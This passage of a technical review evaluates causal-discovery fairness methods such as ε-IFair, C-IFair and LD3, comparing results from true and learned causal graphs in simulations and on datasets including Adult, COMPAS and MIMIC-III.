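| Method | 5 clusters, true | 5 clusters, learned | 10 clusters, true | 10 clusters, learned | 15 clusters, true | 15 clusters, learned |
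| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε-IFair | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 0.069 | 0.014 ± 0.009 | 0.071 | 0.018 ± 0.005 | 0.040 |
| ℓ-IFair | 0.019 ± 0.009 | 0.069 | 0.018 ± 0.006 | 0.072 | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 0.052 |
| C-IFair | 0.021 ± 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.014 ± 0.007 | 0.056 | 0.013 ± 0.006 | 0.020 |

With 5 clusters, using the true equivalence class instead of the learned one removes 83% of ε-IFair's unfairness, 72% of ℓ-IFair's and 65% of C-IFair's. The remaining unfairness is roughly an upper limit on how much comes from knowing the graph only up to equivalence, because it also includes unfairness from the finite penalty weight and from errors in the propensity and density models. Estimation error therefore adds more unfairness than equivalence does in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is C-IFair with 15 clusters, where learning the graph adds only 0.007 to an unfairness of 0.013.

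RMSE also falls in eight of the nine cases, for example from 0.660 to 0.582 for C-IFair with 10 clusters, so the improvement does not come from sacrificing accuracy. The exception is ε-IFair with 5 clusters, where RMSE rises from 0.647 to 0.655. A stricter penalty could not explain this pattern, since it would normally make predictions less accurate.

If the unfairness scores are squared distances, like the training penalty, they exaggerate the ratios. Taking square roots turns ε-IFair's scores of 0.012 and 0.069 into 0.11 and 0.26. The second is then 2.4 times the first instead of nearly six times, but estimation error still accounts for more than half of the total.

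C-IFair's fairness advantage in these sparse graphs disappears once every method has the true class. With 5 clusters it is the least fair of the three, with 10 it ties with ε-IFair, and with 15 it falls between the other two. Its advantage with learned graphs must therefore come mainly from the graphs rather than from how it penalises unfairness. This fits the argument for clustering that a smaller graph is easier to learn. C-IFair still has the lowest RMSE with 5 and 10 clusters, so a heavier penalty might reduce its unfairness to ε-IFair's level.

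Learning errors are even more damaging in the nonlinear datasets. With 10 clusters, ε-IFair has an unfairness of 0.027 with the learned graph, about the same as Full's 0.026, so the penalty doesn't reduce unfairness. With the true class, ε-IFair's unfairness is 0.004. With 15 clusters, its unfairness is 0.023 with the learned graph and 0.001 with the true class, compared with 0.021 for Full. Using the true class also lowers accuracy somewhat in these datasets, with RMSE rising from 0.953 to 1.019 with 10 clusters but only from 0.962 to 0.975 with 15.

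Linear discovery methods are bound to perform poorly on these datasets. For example, a cause that is symmetrically distributed around zero is uncorrelated with its cosine.

### Simulations with smaller samples and single variables

Zuo and colleagues instead derived the CPDAG from the true DAG in their 2022 simulations of the Fair and FairRelax models, and added some randomly chosen true arrows as background knowledge. They justified skipping discovery by noting that current algorithms recover the CPDAG accurately in simulations if the sample is large enough. Their datasets had 1,000 rows, whereas Chikahara found that learning errors substantially worsened the results even with 5,000.

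This design measures fairly directly what is lost by knowing only the graph's equivalence class, because FairRelax uses possible descendants of the sensitive attribute and Fair does not. The table shows averages over 100 random graphs of each size, each with twice as many edges as variables. Unfairness here is the absolute difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, so its values are not comparable with the MMD scores above.

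| Variables | Unfairness, Full | Unfairness, FairRelax | RMSE, Full | RMSE, FairRelax | RMSE, Fair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.621 | 1.031 | 1.137 |
| 20 | 0.203 | 0.019 | 0.595 | 0.818 | 0.952 |
| 30 | 0.155 | 0.020 | 0.597 | 0.797 | 1.024 |
| 40 | 0.095 | 0.009 | 0.600 | 0.755 | 0.800 |

FairRelax, which treats every ambiguous feature as safe, has on average only 8% to 13% of Full's unfairness, but some cases are much worse. With ten variables, the standard deviation of its unfairness is 0.123, more than five times the mean. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to about ten of every 100 graphs, in which nearly all the features were descendants of the sensitive attribute.

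When they learned the graph with GES, the unfairness of Fair with ten variables rose from zero to 0.079, more than three times that of FairRelax with the true class. The comparison is rough, because the added arrows had already resolved some of the ambiguity for FairRelax, but it also suggests that estimation error is the larger problem.

Li and colleagues learned their graphs with PC, again from 1,000 rows and with twice as many edges as variables. They measured unfairness as the root mean squared difference between predictions under the two interventions. With ten variables and the lower of two noise levels, unfairness was 0.195 for Full, 0.128 for Fair and 0.119 for ℓ-IFair. Fair's unfairness would be zero with the correct CPDAG, but here it was two thirds of Full's. At the higher noise level it was 28% of Full's, close to the 30% in Zuo and colleagues' GES experiment.

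Learning errors thus seem to cost very different amounts in different simulations. Several features of the designs could contribute:

- A ten-variable graph has 45 possible edges and a 45-variable graph has 990, so the smaller graph offers far fewer opportunities for mistakes.
- A sample of 1,000 rows works in the other direction, because it hides more of the weak dependences than 5,000 rows do.
- True arrows supplied as background knowledge can correct some errors before they affect the predictions.

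Li and colleagues provide direct evidence for the last of these. Without background knowledge, their search for adjustment sets had an average precision of 0.438 and a recall of 0.265. Knowing 10% of the true arrows made no difference, but knowing half of them raised precision to 0.742 and recall to 0.400. The unfairness of Fair and ℓ-IFair also fell. Low recall is a serious weakness for a method that guards against the worst case, because the method can only consider the parent sets it has found.

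ℓ-IFair's unfairness also rose with the number of parents of the sensitive attribute, from 0.035 with none to 0.096 with two and 0.103 with four. This is encouraging for attributes such as sex, which nothing else in the data can cause, but less so for disability or marital status.

ℓ-IFair was only slightly fairer than Fair in these simulations, by much less than the standard deviations. Its clearer advantage was accuracy, with an RMSE of 0.623 instead of 0.747 in the ten-variable case. Chikahara found the reverse: with 5 clusters, ℓ-IFair's RMSE of 0.875 was worse than the 0.739 of a model that drops every definite descendant cluster. Poor tuning of the penalty for a different type of outcome seems a likely reason.

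For ε-IFair, Zuo and colleagues used the true CPDAG and added any knowledge needed to compute the effect of the sensitive attribute. They generated ten graphs of each size, from 5 to 30 variables, with 1,000 rows of data per graph. At some penalty weights, ε-IFair was almost as fair as a model that used only definite non-descendants and almost as accurate as Full. The optimisation can therefore work well when neither equivalence nor estimation error interferes. The results provide little evidence about performance with a learned graph, because the effects in these graphs could be as small as 0.1, which PC would often miss in a sample of 1,000.

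### Dense graphs

The conclusion about equivalence does not hold for every method in denser graphs. Chikahara repeated the experiment with an average of four neighbours per variable instead of two. The table shows unfairness on the linear datasets. Full scored 0.099 with 10 clusters and 0.061 with 15.

| Method | 10 clusters, true | 10 clusters, learned | 15 clusters, true | 15 clusters, learned |
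| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε-IFair | 0.015 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.302 |
| ℓ-IFair | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| C-IFair | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

With 15 clusters and a learned graph, ε-IFair is five times as unfair as a model with no fairness penalty. Even with the true class, it is less fair than Full. Chikahara attributes this to undirected edges between the sensitive features and others, which violate the method's main condition. Penalizing a miscalculated effect can make a model more discriminatory, because training may reduce the calculated effect by increasing the real one.

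In this setting, ε-IFair therefore performs much worse with the true equivalence class than with the true graph, although learning errors worsen it even more. The loss is much smaller for ℓ-IFair and C-IFair because both allow for undirected edges at the sensitive attribute. C-IFair still has an advantage when all methods have the true class. It is the fairest with 10 clusters, and with 15 it matches ℓ-IFair's unfairness with a much lower RMSE (0.511 compared with 0.685).

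### Other tests of C-IFair

Chikahara tested C-IFair with inadmissible partitions by finding two arrows in the true graph and grouping their endpoints so that each cluster influenced the other. C-IFair's unfairness was 0.072, 0.041 and 0.027 for the three sizes. Dropping the clusters that the learned graph showed as definite descendants gave unfairness of 0.069, 0.042 and 0.031, with almost the same accuracy.

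ε-IFair and ℓ-IFair do not use the partition for discovery, yet some of their results were also much worse than in the main experiment. With 15 clusters, ε-IFair's unfairness was 0.091 instead of 0.040. One possible reason is that the partition also determines which three variables count as sensitive. If one of them affects a feature that affects another, intervening on all three is a harder problem even with a graph over single variables. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole change in C-IFair's results to the cluster graph.

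C-IFair did better than ε-IFair in the experiment with admissible features, where the admissible cluster was always an effect of the sensitive one. On linear data, its unfairness was 0.058, 0.015 and 0.024, compared with 0.099, 0.026 and 0.039 for ε-IFair. The previous section described a case in which C-IFair adjusts for education and therefore misses an unfair effect. Such cases evidently did not outweigh the others in the random graphs, though some may have occurred without showing in the averages. There was no comparison with ℓ-IFair, whose published code does not support admissible features.

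Another test used a nine-variable graph in which a parent of the sensitive attribute appears in a connection mark, so C-IFair had to enlarge its adjustment set. C-IFair's unfairness was 0.025, practically the same as ε-IFair's 0.026 and ℓ-IFair's 0.027, but it was more accurate. Chikahara takes this as evidence that the enlargement step works. The natural comparison would have been with a version of C-IFair without that step, especially since the parents alone seem sufficient.

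Cluster size made no consistent difference to fairness. With 30 variables, a different set of nonlinear functions, and clusters of six, three and two variables, C-IFair's unfairness was 0.012, 0.022 and 0.012 respectively. However, changing the cluster size also changed the number of sensitive features and outcomes, so the prediction problem differed between settings.

### Does CLOC learn better graphs than PC?

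If C-IFair benefits from a better graph, CLOC should make fewer mistakes than PC. To compare them, one can run PC on the single variables and then group the variables in its output. The usual score is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges to add, remove or redirect to obtain the true graph.

Anand and colleagues tried this with Gaussian data on 4 to 256 variables, grouped into 3 to 8 clusters, with sample sizes of 500, 1,000 and 3,000. CLOC needed far fewer independence tests, but the two methods ended up at similar distances from the true cluster DAG, so the main benefit was reduced computation.

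They also scored each method against the graph it would produce with perfect test results. CLOC was more accurate by this measure, which suggests it is less sensitive to sampling noise. But CLOC also has less to get right, since its target can contain fewer arrows.

Chikahara found a clearer difference on the linear datasets with 15 clusters, where CLOC's graphs were closer to the true cluster DAG than those from PC followed by clustering. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Anand and colleagues used at most eight clusters. Their larger graphs had very large clusters, which uncorrected pairwise tests handle poorly. With 256 variables in eight equal clusters, comparing two clusters involves up to 1,024 pairs of variables. At α = 0.01, two unrelated clusters would produce about ten false rejections, so CLOC would almost never find them independent.

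Chikahara warns that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the two procedures estimate different graphs. ℓ-IFair also never uses the clustered graph, so errors in that graph are weak evidence about ℓ-IFair's predictions.

The distance is an imperfect guide to fairness because it weights every edge equally, while ℓ-IFair and C-IFair depend mostly on the edges around the sensitive attribute. One reversed arrow at gender may hide its entire effect, even though ten errors elsewhere in the graph may be harmless. It would help to know whether the datasets with the worst graphs also had the least fair predictions, but the paper gives only separate averages for distance and fairness.

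### Where the learning errors could come from

Replacing a learned graph with the true one removes errors due to sampling noise, an unsuitable test, a poor threshold and a search that stops too early. Chikahara's experiment measures the combined effect of these errors but cannot separate them.

The effect of the threshold is the hardest to assess, because PC and CLOC always used α = 0.01. The results do not show whether 0.001 or 0.05 would have led to fairer predictions, or whether the best value changes between 15 and 45 variables. ε-IFair used GES, which has a different threshold, yet its unfairness was nearly identical to ℓ-IFair's with 5 and 10 clusters. The choice between PC and GES may have hardly mattered in those graphs, or the similarity may be a coincidence, since ε-IFair and ℓ-IFair use their graphs in different ways and had different penalty weights.

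Weak effects are probably not the main difficulty in the linear datasets. Even the smallest weight, 0.5, produces a correlation of about 0.12 between two binary variables with no other causes, which is above the cut-off of 0.036 for 5,000 rows at α = 0.01. Cancellation or conditioning can still weaken such an effect.

The mismatch between the Fisher z test and binary data is a more definite problem. Suppose a numerical feature with variance 1 influences two binary features, each with a weight of 2, the largest in the design. The binary features are independent given the numerical one, but their probabilities follow an S-shaped curve that linear regression cannot fit, which leaves a partial correlation of about 0.043. PC would keep a false edge between them more than half the time. Running the same experiment on purely Gaussian data would show how much of the unfairness comes from this mismatch.

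All these simulations also lack unmeasured common causes of two features. The gap between true and learned graphs therefore doesn't reflect errors from such causes, which may be the most common problem in personnel data. One could study these errors by deleting a common cause from each simulated dataset before learning the graph, while still using the full equations to measure unfairness.

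## Real datasets on which different algorithms give different graphs

Without a true graph to check against, researchers who use real data compare an algorithm's graph with those from other algorithms, with an expert's graph, or with one from an earlier paper. Each of these substitutes has problems, and the algorithms often disagree about the arrows that an audit depends on.

### How much discrimination each graph implies

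Binkytė and colleagues ran several discovery algorithms on the same data and calculated how much discrimination each graph implied. They used PC, FCI, GES, LiNGAM and the Suppes-Bayes causal network (SBCN). LiNGAM assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, which lets it direct every edge. SBCN has a node for each value of a variable, such as "unmarried", and draws arrows from earlier conditions to later ones that they make more likely.

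On a simulated Gaussian dataset with six variables and 100,000 rows, PC, FCI and GES all returned the same correct equivalence class. LiNGAM did not, but it recovered the correct graph when the noise was uniform instead of Gaussian.

With real data, the algorithms no longer agreed. COMPAS is a dataset of defendants from Broward County, Florida. Binkytė and colleagues used five of its variables: race, sex, age, prior offences, and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. The graphs from PC and FCI had an arrow directly from race to reoffending, but those from GES and SBCN did not. Binkytė and colleagues count every direct effect as discriminatory, so their conclusion about discrimination depends on the choice of algorithm.

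They suggest that the threshold for keeping an edge may matter here, which is plausible because PC and GES have different thresholds. In a Gaussian dataset of 6,000 people, PC at α = 0.01 needs a partial correlation of about 0.033 to keep an edge, while GES with TETRAD's default penalty needs about 0.054 to add one. A weak effect of race could easily fall between these two values.

The total effect of race ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the graph. The indirect effect varied even between graphs in the equivalence class that PC returned. The table shows the part of the indirect effect that runs through age and sex, which Binkytė and colleagues treat as illegitimate routes. Positive values mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants.

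| DAG in the PC class | Indirect effect through age and sex |
| --- | --- |
| race → age, race → sex | 0.096 |
| age → race → sex | −0.064 |
| sex → race → age | −0.018 |

They found similar variation in the Adult dataset, using seven variables and 32,561 people. SBCN's graph had a direct arrow from sex to income, but those from PC, FCI and GES did not. With PC and FCI, the indirect effect of sex on income through marital status and age was 0.184 if sex influences age and −0.003 if age influences sex. With GES, it was at least 0.119. The effect through education, which they consider legitimate, was up to 0.132 with PC and FCI, but zero or slightly negative with GES.

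The most important ambiguity in both datasets concerns variables that cannot cause each other. Ruling out graphs in which age causes race or sex would leave only the first row of the table for COMPAS, and 0.184 for Adult, but race and sex do not cause age either. These variables are probably dependent because of who enters the data. COMPAS contains only people who were arrested, and Adult only people who were working.

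If so, an auditor should adjust for age as if it were a confounder. This treats age as a cause of race or sex, which is impossible, but it gives the more sensible calculation. In COMPAS, only FCI allows adjusting for both age and sex, and the total effect is then 5.0 points instead of 12.5. In Adult, adjusting for age with the GES graph reduces the total effect of sex from 19.6 points to 15.7.

### Visible, absent and unresolved paths

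Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran PC, GES and FCI on a larger set of Adult's features and looked for directed paths from sex, race, age and marital status to salary. They distinguish three results:

- A path is visible if the graph contains it with every edge directed.
- It is absent if the graph contains no such path.
- It is unresolved if the graph connects the variables but leaves the direction of some edge open.

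PC's graph had a direct arrow from sex to salary and indirect paths through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours. GES's graph was much sparser. It kept the direct path from sex to salary but had no directed path from race. In FCI's graph, the only fully directed path to salary from any of the four attributes started at marital status.

An absent path is weak evidence that an effect does not exist. GES may have found no path from race because the effect was too small to outweigh the penalty for another edge, or because Adult lacks the relevant features. Zanna and colleagues therefore recommend writing that the analysis identified no path from race, rather than writing that race has no effect.

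Some of the unresolved paths may be resolvable. As in the earlier hiring example, an edge with a circle at sex and an arrowhead at salary would establish an effect, because nothing causes sex. Zanna and colleagues count only fully directed paths, so this one would still be unresolved under their criterion.

They propose documenting such disagreements in a Causal Card, a form that accompanies a fairness claim when it passes from analysts to auditors or managers. It records six things:

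- the decision and the exact claim
- the causal graph or graphs
- the main assumptions and omissions
- whether the result holds under plausible alternatives
- whether the claim is stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
- what the organisation decided to do

They rate each claim separately because the same graph can support one conclusion well and another badly. In their example card for Adult, they classify the claim as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and advise against any categorical claim based on a single algorithm.

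This seems useful, but the example card names the three algorithms without giving PC's significance level, its independence test or the score GES used. Someone who reads that PC and GES disagree about race can't tell whether a different significance level would have made them agree. The card also gives no way to decide which alternatives are plausible enough to include. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge this, and have not tested whether organisations would use the cards well.

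Their PC graph also disagrees with the PC graph of Binkytė and colleagues, which has no direct arrow from sex to income. The larger feature set does not obviously explain this, because more features give PC more conditioning sets and so more chances to delete the arrow. Differences in how the variables were coded, the independence test or the assumed order of events may be responsible. Graphs learned from Adult can therefore differ even when the algorithm is the same.

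### What an expert's graph can check

One alternative is to ask an expert for a reference graph. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* for the records of 299 heart-failure patients. The dataset has 13 variables, including gender, smoking, diabetes, ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat), several blood measurements and whether the patient died.

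The expert's graph connects 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. The distance in the table counts only edges to add or remove, regardless of their direction.

| Algorithm | Edges found | Edges also in the expert's graph | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC | 11 | 7 | 24 |
| FCI | 11 | 7 | 24 |
| GES | 7 | 6 | 22 |
| LiNGAM | 13 | 10 | 20 |

PC and FCI did only slightly better than a graph with no edges, which would have a distance of 27. Their edges were still much more accurate than guesses. The expert's graph connects 35% of all pairs, compared with 64% of the pairs that PC connected and 86% of those that GES connected.

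The missing edges do not show that the expert was wrong. With 299 patients, the Fisher z test rejects independence only if the correlation is at least about 0.11, even at α = 0.05. Many real medical effects are weaker than that, and an expert can know about them from larger studies.

Nagesh and colleagues then estimated how gender affects the risk of death, using only the expert's graph and FCI's. The direct effect was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with FCI's, and the indirect effect was −4.5 and +5.0, respectively. Neither change of sign means much, because the estimates based on the expert's graph had standard deviations above 39 points. The contribution of ejection fraction fell from 3.6% to 2.4%.

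The two graphs differ more clearly in how they classify the other features. These are mediators in the expert's graph, but all except ejection fraction are confounders in FCI's graph. This seems implausible for smoking, because gender plausibly influences whether people smoke, but smoking does not influence gender, and a common cause of the two is hard to imagine. An auditor could reject this classification without a reference graph.

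An expert's graph is therefore useful for checking the order of events and well-established mechanisms, and for spotting absurd arrows. It is less useful for deciding whether an effect is direct, because that depends on which other variables are in the dataset. It also doesn't give the size of an effect, which an audit needs too.

This graph is also limited because it relies on one expert and the medical literature. It also contains cycles, so no algorithm that returns a DAG could reproduce it exactly. Ignoring edge direction makes the comparison possible, but removes the information that separates mediators from confounders.

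### C-IFair on Adult, German credit and OULAD

Chikahara evaluated C-IFair, the method based on a graph over clusters, using published graphs as the reference. The table shows means and standard deviations over 20 random seeds for three datasets. AUC, the measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC, Adult | Unfairness, Adult | AUC, German credit | Unfairness, German credit | AUC, OULAD | Unfairness, OULAD |
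| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 0.709 ± 0.009 | 0 | 0.582 ± 0.004 | 0 | 0.628 ± 0.015 | 0 |
| Full | 0.874 ± 0.004 | 0.030 ± 0.024 | 0.762 ± 0.060 | 0.173 ± 0.011 | 0.697 ± 0.024 | 0.061 ± 0.001 |
| Unaware | 0.805 ± 0.049 | 0.018 ± 0.014 | 0.695 ± 0.061 | 0.101 ± 0.013 | 0.654 ± 0.019 | 0.004 ± 0.000 |
| ε-IFair | 0.812 ± 0.006 | 0.015 ± 0.012 | 0.756 ± 0.008 | 0.082 ± 0.000 | 0.641 ± 0.005 | 0.005 ± 0.002 |
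| ℓ-IFair | 0.764 ± 0.002 | 0.015 ± 0.008 | 0.750 ± 0.035 | 0.151 ± 0.011 | 0.639 ± 0.011 | 0.003 ± 0.001 |
| C-IFair | 0.829 ± 0.021 | 0.014 ± 0.010 | 0.760 ± 0.061 | 0.065 ± 0.008 | 0.660 ± 0.018 | 0.001 ± 0.000 |

C-IFair has the best average on every measure among the last four methods. On Adult, its advantage in fairness is negligible, but it is more accurate than ε-IFair and ℓ-IFair. Its most impressive result is on German credit, where it is considerably fairer than the others and nearly as accurate as Full. On OULAD, just leaving out disability removes 93% of the unfairness.

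These results provide little evidence about the benefits of clustering. In Adult, gender is clustered with race, marital status with relationship, and education with native country. German credit has only two clusters with more than one variable, and OULAD has none. C-IFair's lead on OULAD must therefore come from something other than clustering, such as its penalty, its tuning or the additional test that CLOC runs before it identifies a collider.

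The standard deviations also reflect fewer sources of variation than they did in the simulations, where each run used a new graph and new data. Here, all 20 runs for a dataset use the same records and the same reference graph, so an error in that graph would affect every run.

### Where the Adult reference graph came from

To measure unfairness on real data, Chikahara uses the same weighting as in C-IFair's training, but takes the adjustment set from the reference graph. Chikahara describes the reference graphs as based on domain knowledge or causal discovery. The Adult graph is based on causal discovery, and the graphs for German credit and OULAD come from Watson and colleagues (2021) and Kim and Kim (2025).

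The graph goes back to Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, which appeared at a conference in 2017. They ran the original PC algorithm in TETRAD at α = 0.01 on 11 variables. To keep computation manageable, they reduced each variable to two values. They also assumed that sex has no causes and sorted the variables into three time-ordered tiers.

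Other studies used PC at the same α on Adult but chose different tiers. *Fairness through Equality of Effort* (2019) follows an earlier design by the same group but puts working hours and type of employer before income.

| Study | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sex, age, race, native country | Education, marital status | All others, including income |
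| *Fairness through Equality of Effort* | Sex, age | Education, marital status, type of employer, working hours | Income |
| Binkytė and colleagues | Sex, age | Education, marital status | Type of employer, working hours, income |

Two of these orderings allow income to influence working hours, and one rules it out. If working hours are an effect of income, they cannot explain any of the income gap between men and women. The data alone may not show which variable affects the other, so the choice of tiers can determine whether an auditor considers working hours as an explanation for the gap.

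The number of rows is also odd. Zhang and colleagues and *Fairness through Equality of Effort* both report 65,123, but Adult has only 48,842. The difference is 16,281, which is the number of rows in the dataset's standard test file and also the number left after removing the 32,561 that Binkytė and colleagues used. Most likely, the test file was included in the analysis twice. Independence tests would then treat the sample as larger than it is, and a nominal α of 0.01 would behave like roughly 0.035.

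Reducing every variable to two values may also have added false edges, as in the earlier example of a test score split at its median. The direct arrow from sex to income in this graph could be one of them, but its estimated effect is only 2.5 percentage points, below the five-point limit that Zhang and colleagues use for discrimination. They estimate the effect through marital status at 17.5 points.

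That second figure is far from the −0.003 in one of Binkytė and colleagues' graphs, partly because the two groups classify causal paths differently. Suppose sex affects education, education affects marital status, and marital status affects income. Zhang and colleagues count this path as discriminatory because it includes marital status, while Binkytė and colleagues count it as legitimate because it includes education. Two auditors could therefore use the same graph and still report very different amounts of discrimination.

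Chikahara's evaluation on Adult is partly circular, because the reference graph and the graphs under evaluation come from much the same data. C-IFair and ℓ-IFair also use α = 0.01 and, like PC, assume that no common causes are missing. If an unrecorded common cause produces a false edge in the learned graph, it can produce the same one in the reference graph, and the evaluation will not reveal the error. Oracle scores zero for a similar reason. It uses only features that the reference graph classifies as unaffected by gender and race, and the evaluation measures unfairness with that same graph.

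For the other methods, the circularity probably matters less than it seems. The experiment has no admissible features, so the adjustment set depends only on back-door paths into gender and race. If neither has a parent, the set is empty, and unfairness is the difference between the predictions for the observed groups. Most of the reference graph then doesn't affect the score. Age and native country are in the same tier as race, so either could be its parent, but few other arrows into race are possible.

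There is also no sign that the reference graph favoured methods similar to PC, since ε-IFair used GES and its unfairness on Adult was the same as ℓ-IFair's. The more serious limitation is that such a score cannot show whether a method learned the right graph, because two methods with very different graphs can score equally well if their predictions differ little between groups.

### LD3, a test for direct discrimination only

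An auditor who wants to know only whether discrimination is direct does not need to learn most of the graph. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, prove that it is enough to compare men and women within each combination of the decision's other direct causes. In their example, a university admits about 43% of both genders overall, and the rates are also equal within each subject. But among applicants with similar test scores who chose the same subject, the rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points. Both test score and subject affect admission, so the auditor has to condition on both.

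Finding these causes is the purpose of LD3, from Maasch, Gan and colleagues, in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove features that are independent of both the sensitive attribute and the decision, and features that are independent of the decision once the sensitive attribute is known. Set aside features that are independent of the sensitive attribute but become dependent on it given the decision.
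2. Test whether each remaining feature depends on the decision given the sensitive attribute, all other remaining features and those set aside. Those that do are direct causes of the decision.
3. Test the features set aside in the same way, given the sensitive attribute, the causes from step 2 and one another.
4. Test whether the sensitive attribute and the decision are independent given the direct causes from step 2. If they are dependent, report a direct effect.

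LD3 runs at most about five tests per feature, plus one at the end. With ten features besides the sensitive attribute and the decision, that makes at most 51 tests, compared with 67,584 possible tests for PC.

LD3 is correct in large samples if its tests are correct, faithfulness holds, the decision affects none of the other features, and the data include all of the decision's direct causes. Other causes can be hidden. For example, an unrecorded region may influence both nationality and schooling, as long as it does not influence the hiring decision directly. But LD3 would fail in the earlier example of the friend at the firm, because the friend's recommendation affects hiring and nobody recorded it.

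Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to 6,150 people in COMPAS, with the COMPAS software's risk score as the decision. LD3, PC and LDECC, another local method, all found a direct effect of race on the score. Only LD3 identified juvenile offences as a cause of the score, and it did so at all three significance levels tested. According to the developer's documentation, the score does use juvenile delinquency. The other methods took 46 times as long as LD3 on average.

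LD3 and PC agree that race has a direct effect, but both could be wrong. The COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, but it asks about many things that are missing from the public dataset. The apparent direct effect may therefore come from missing answers that differ between black and white defendants. This would violate LD3's assumption that the data include every direct cause, and PC would also wrongly find a direct effect. Maasch and colleagues note that unobserved variables could explain part of the effect.

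When the outcome was actual reoffending within two years instead of the risk score, LD3 found no significant direct effect of race. PC and LDECC alternated between a highly significant effect and none.

They also studied who receives a liver transplant in the United States, using data on 21,101 patients from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. LD3 found a direct effect of sex in both periods. It also identified known criteria of the allocation policy, including the medical urgency score, age and region. In most settings PC missed some of these criteria, and it returned arrows from weight and height to sex. PC needed at least 479 times as many tests as LD3. The apparent effect of sex could still reflect an unrecorded clinical judgement that differs between men and women.

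LD3's tests can also be weak. In step 2, the algorithm tests each remaining feature while conditioning on all the others and the sensitive attribute. If ten features remain and all the variables are binary, the conditioning variables define 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 6,150 people has about six people per combination. LD3 may then overlook a direct cause of the decision. If gender affects that cause, the path from gender through it to the decision stays open in step 4, and LD3 can report an indirect effect as direct.

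LD3 does not distinguish mediators from confounders, so it cannot measure indirect discrimination, which an auditor may also want to know about. For example, if a firm bases hiring on medical results that gender affects, LD3 can correctly report that gender has no direct effect on hiring even though the process is unfair.

### Graphs from language models

Large language models can use the names and descriptions of variables to propose arrows between them. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GoT-CD, in which a language model suggests several complete graphs that are then merged. The paper compares GoT-CD with PC and GES on a published graph of Alzheimer's disease. PC and GES used 100 rows of data, and the language model used none.

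GoT-CD came closest to the published graph, with an F1 score of 0.76, against 0.65 for GES and 0.31 for PC. F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. But on a larger graph of heart disease in newborns, GoT-CD scored 0.22, below GES at 0.30 and PC at 0.38.

GoT-CD's better score on the Alzheimer's graph did not lead to better conclusions about fairness. In that graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. GoT-CD led to the wrong conclusion about this effect in all five runs, usually because it left out every arrow from sex. Two simpler ways of questioning the language model produced less accurate graphs overall but kept the path from sex to the test score in some runs. Across the three methods, 12 of 15 runs gave the wrong conclusion. All three methods used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may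 do better.

Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, combine a language model's answers with statistics from the data, and use those statistics to help decide which pairs of variables to ask about next. They compare their graphs with those from other methods by counting the direct and indirect paths from sensitive attributes to the outcome. These counts can show that two graphs disagree, but an auditor would still need to estimate the effects, because one strong path can matter more than many weak ones.

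## Studies that vary the significance level or resample the data

Two algorithms can disagree about a dataset only because they apply different thresholds for keeping an edge. Changing the significance level α while keeping the data and the algorithm fixed isolates the effect of the threshold. Chikahara tests how C-IFair responds to cluster size, to clipping extreme weights and to the temperature of the smoothed maximum, but reports no test of α. Maasch and colleagues ran LD3 at three significance levels, but LD3 learns only the direct causes of a decision. A study of patient records varied α for a whole graph.

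### Unjust language in patient records

Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva (2024), in *See Me, Believe Me*, studied wording in doctors' notes that makes patients seem less credible. They used intensive care records from MIMIC-III, with 41,886 patients after cleaning. For each patient they counted four kinds of terms: evidential ("complains"), judgmental ("claims"), negative ("combative") and stigmatizing ("faking"). They divided each count into ten levels and recorded an injustice if a patient was in the top tenth for any of the four.

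The sensitive attributes were all binary: being Black or Latino, being female, and being either 15 or younger or 65 or older. Andrews and colleagues ran FCI and PC at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and did not allow any variable to cause race, gender or age. At α = 0.05, the FCI graph had arrows from race and age to judgmental terms, from race to stigmatizing terms, from age to evidential terms, and from gender to negative terms.

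They report three findings that FCI and PC share:

- Race influences both judgmental and stigmatizing terms.
- Gender is the only demographic cause of negative terms.
- Evidential and stigmatizing terms always contribute directly to injustice.

They present the graph for each α but do not list or count the edges that change, and say only that the graphs show sensitivity to the threshold.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a sample this large the three levels set almost the same threshold for dependence. With the Fisher z test and no conditioning variables, the smallest correlation that counts as a dependence is 0.013 at α = 0.01 and 0.008 at α = 0.10. An edge can change directly only if one of its tests has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. A more demanding check would have included much smaller levels, such as 0.0001.

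Andrews and colleagues also added marital status, religion and insurance type, which reduced the sample to 22,624 patients. They raised α to 0.15 to detect more links. The Fisher z formula then gives a cut-off of 0.0096, the same as for α = 0.05 with 41,886 patients, so the higher α only made up for the smaller sample. The arrows from age to judgmental and evidential terms and from race to stigmatizing terms remained, but gender now acted only through the new variables. It is unclear why this changed, since both the patients and the variables were different.

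Injustice in this dataset is by definition a function of the four term counts, so the learned graphs can also be checked against the truth, which is rarely possible. The graph with the additional variables contains a direct arrow to injustice from a variable outside these four, which must be an error. A linear test could easily lead to this error, since being in the top tenth of any category is not a linear function of the counts.

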